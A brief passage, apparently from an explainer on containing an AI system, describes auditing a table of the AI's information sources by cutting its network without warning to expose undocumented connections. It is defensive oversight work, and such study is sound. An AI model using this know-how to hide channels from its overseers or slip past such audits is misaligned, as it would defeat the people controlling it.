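The table may still miss a connection that nobody thought to write down. Disconnecting the AI's network for a day without warning can reveal such a connection by showing which sources stop reporting. If the satellite pictures stop arriving even though a courier is supposed to bring them, somebody has been printing them from the network. A source that keeps working may still depend on the AI's chips or its reference library, so an outage can add names to the table but can't justify removing any.
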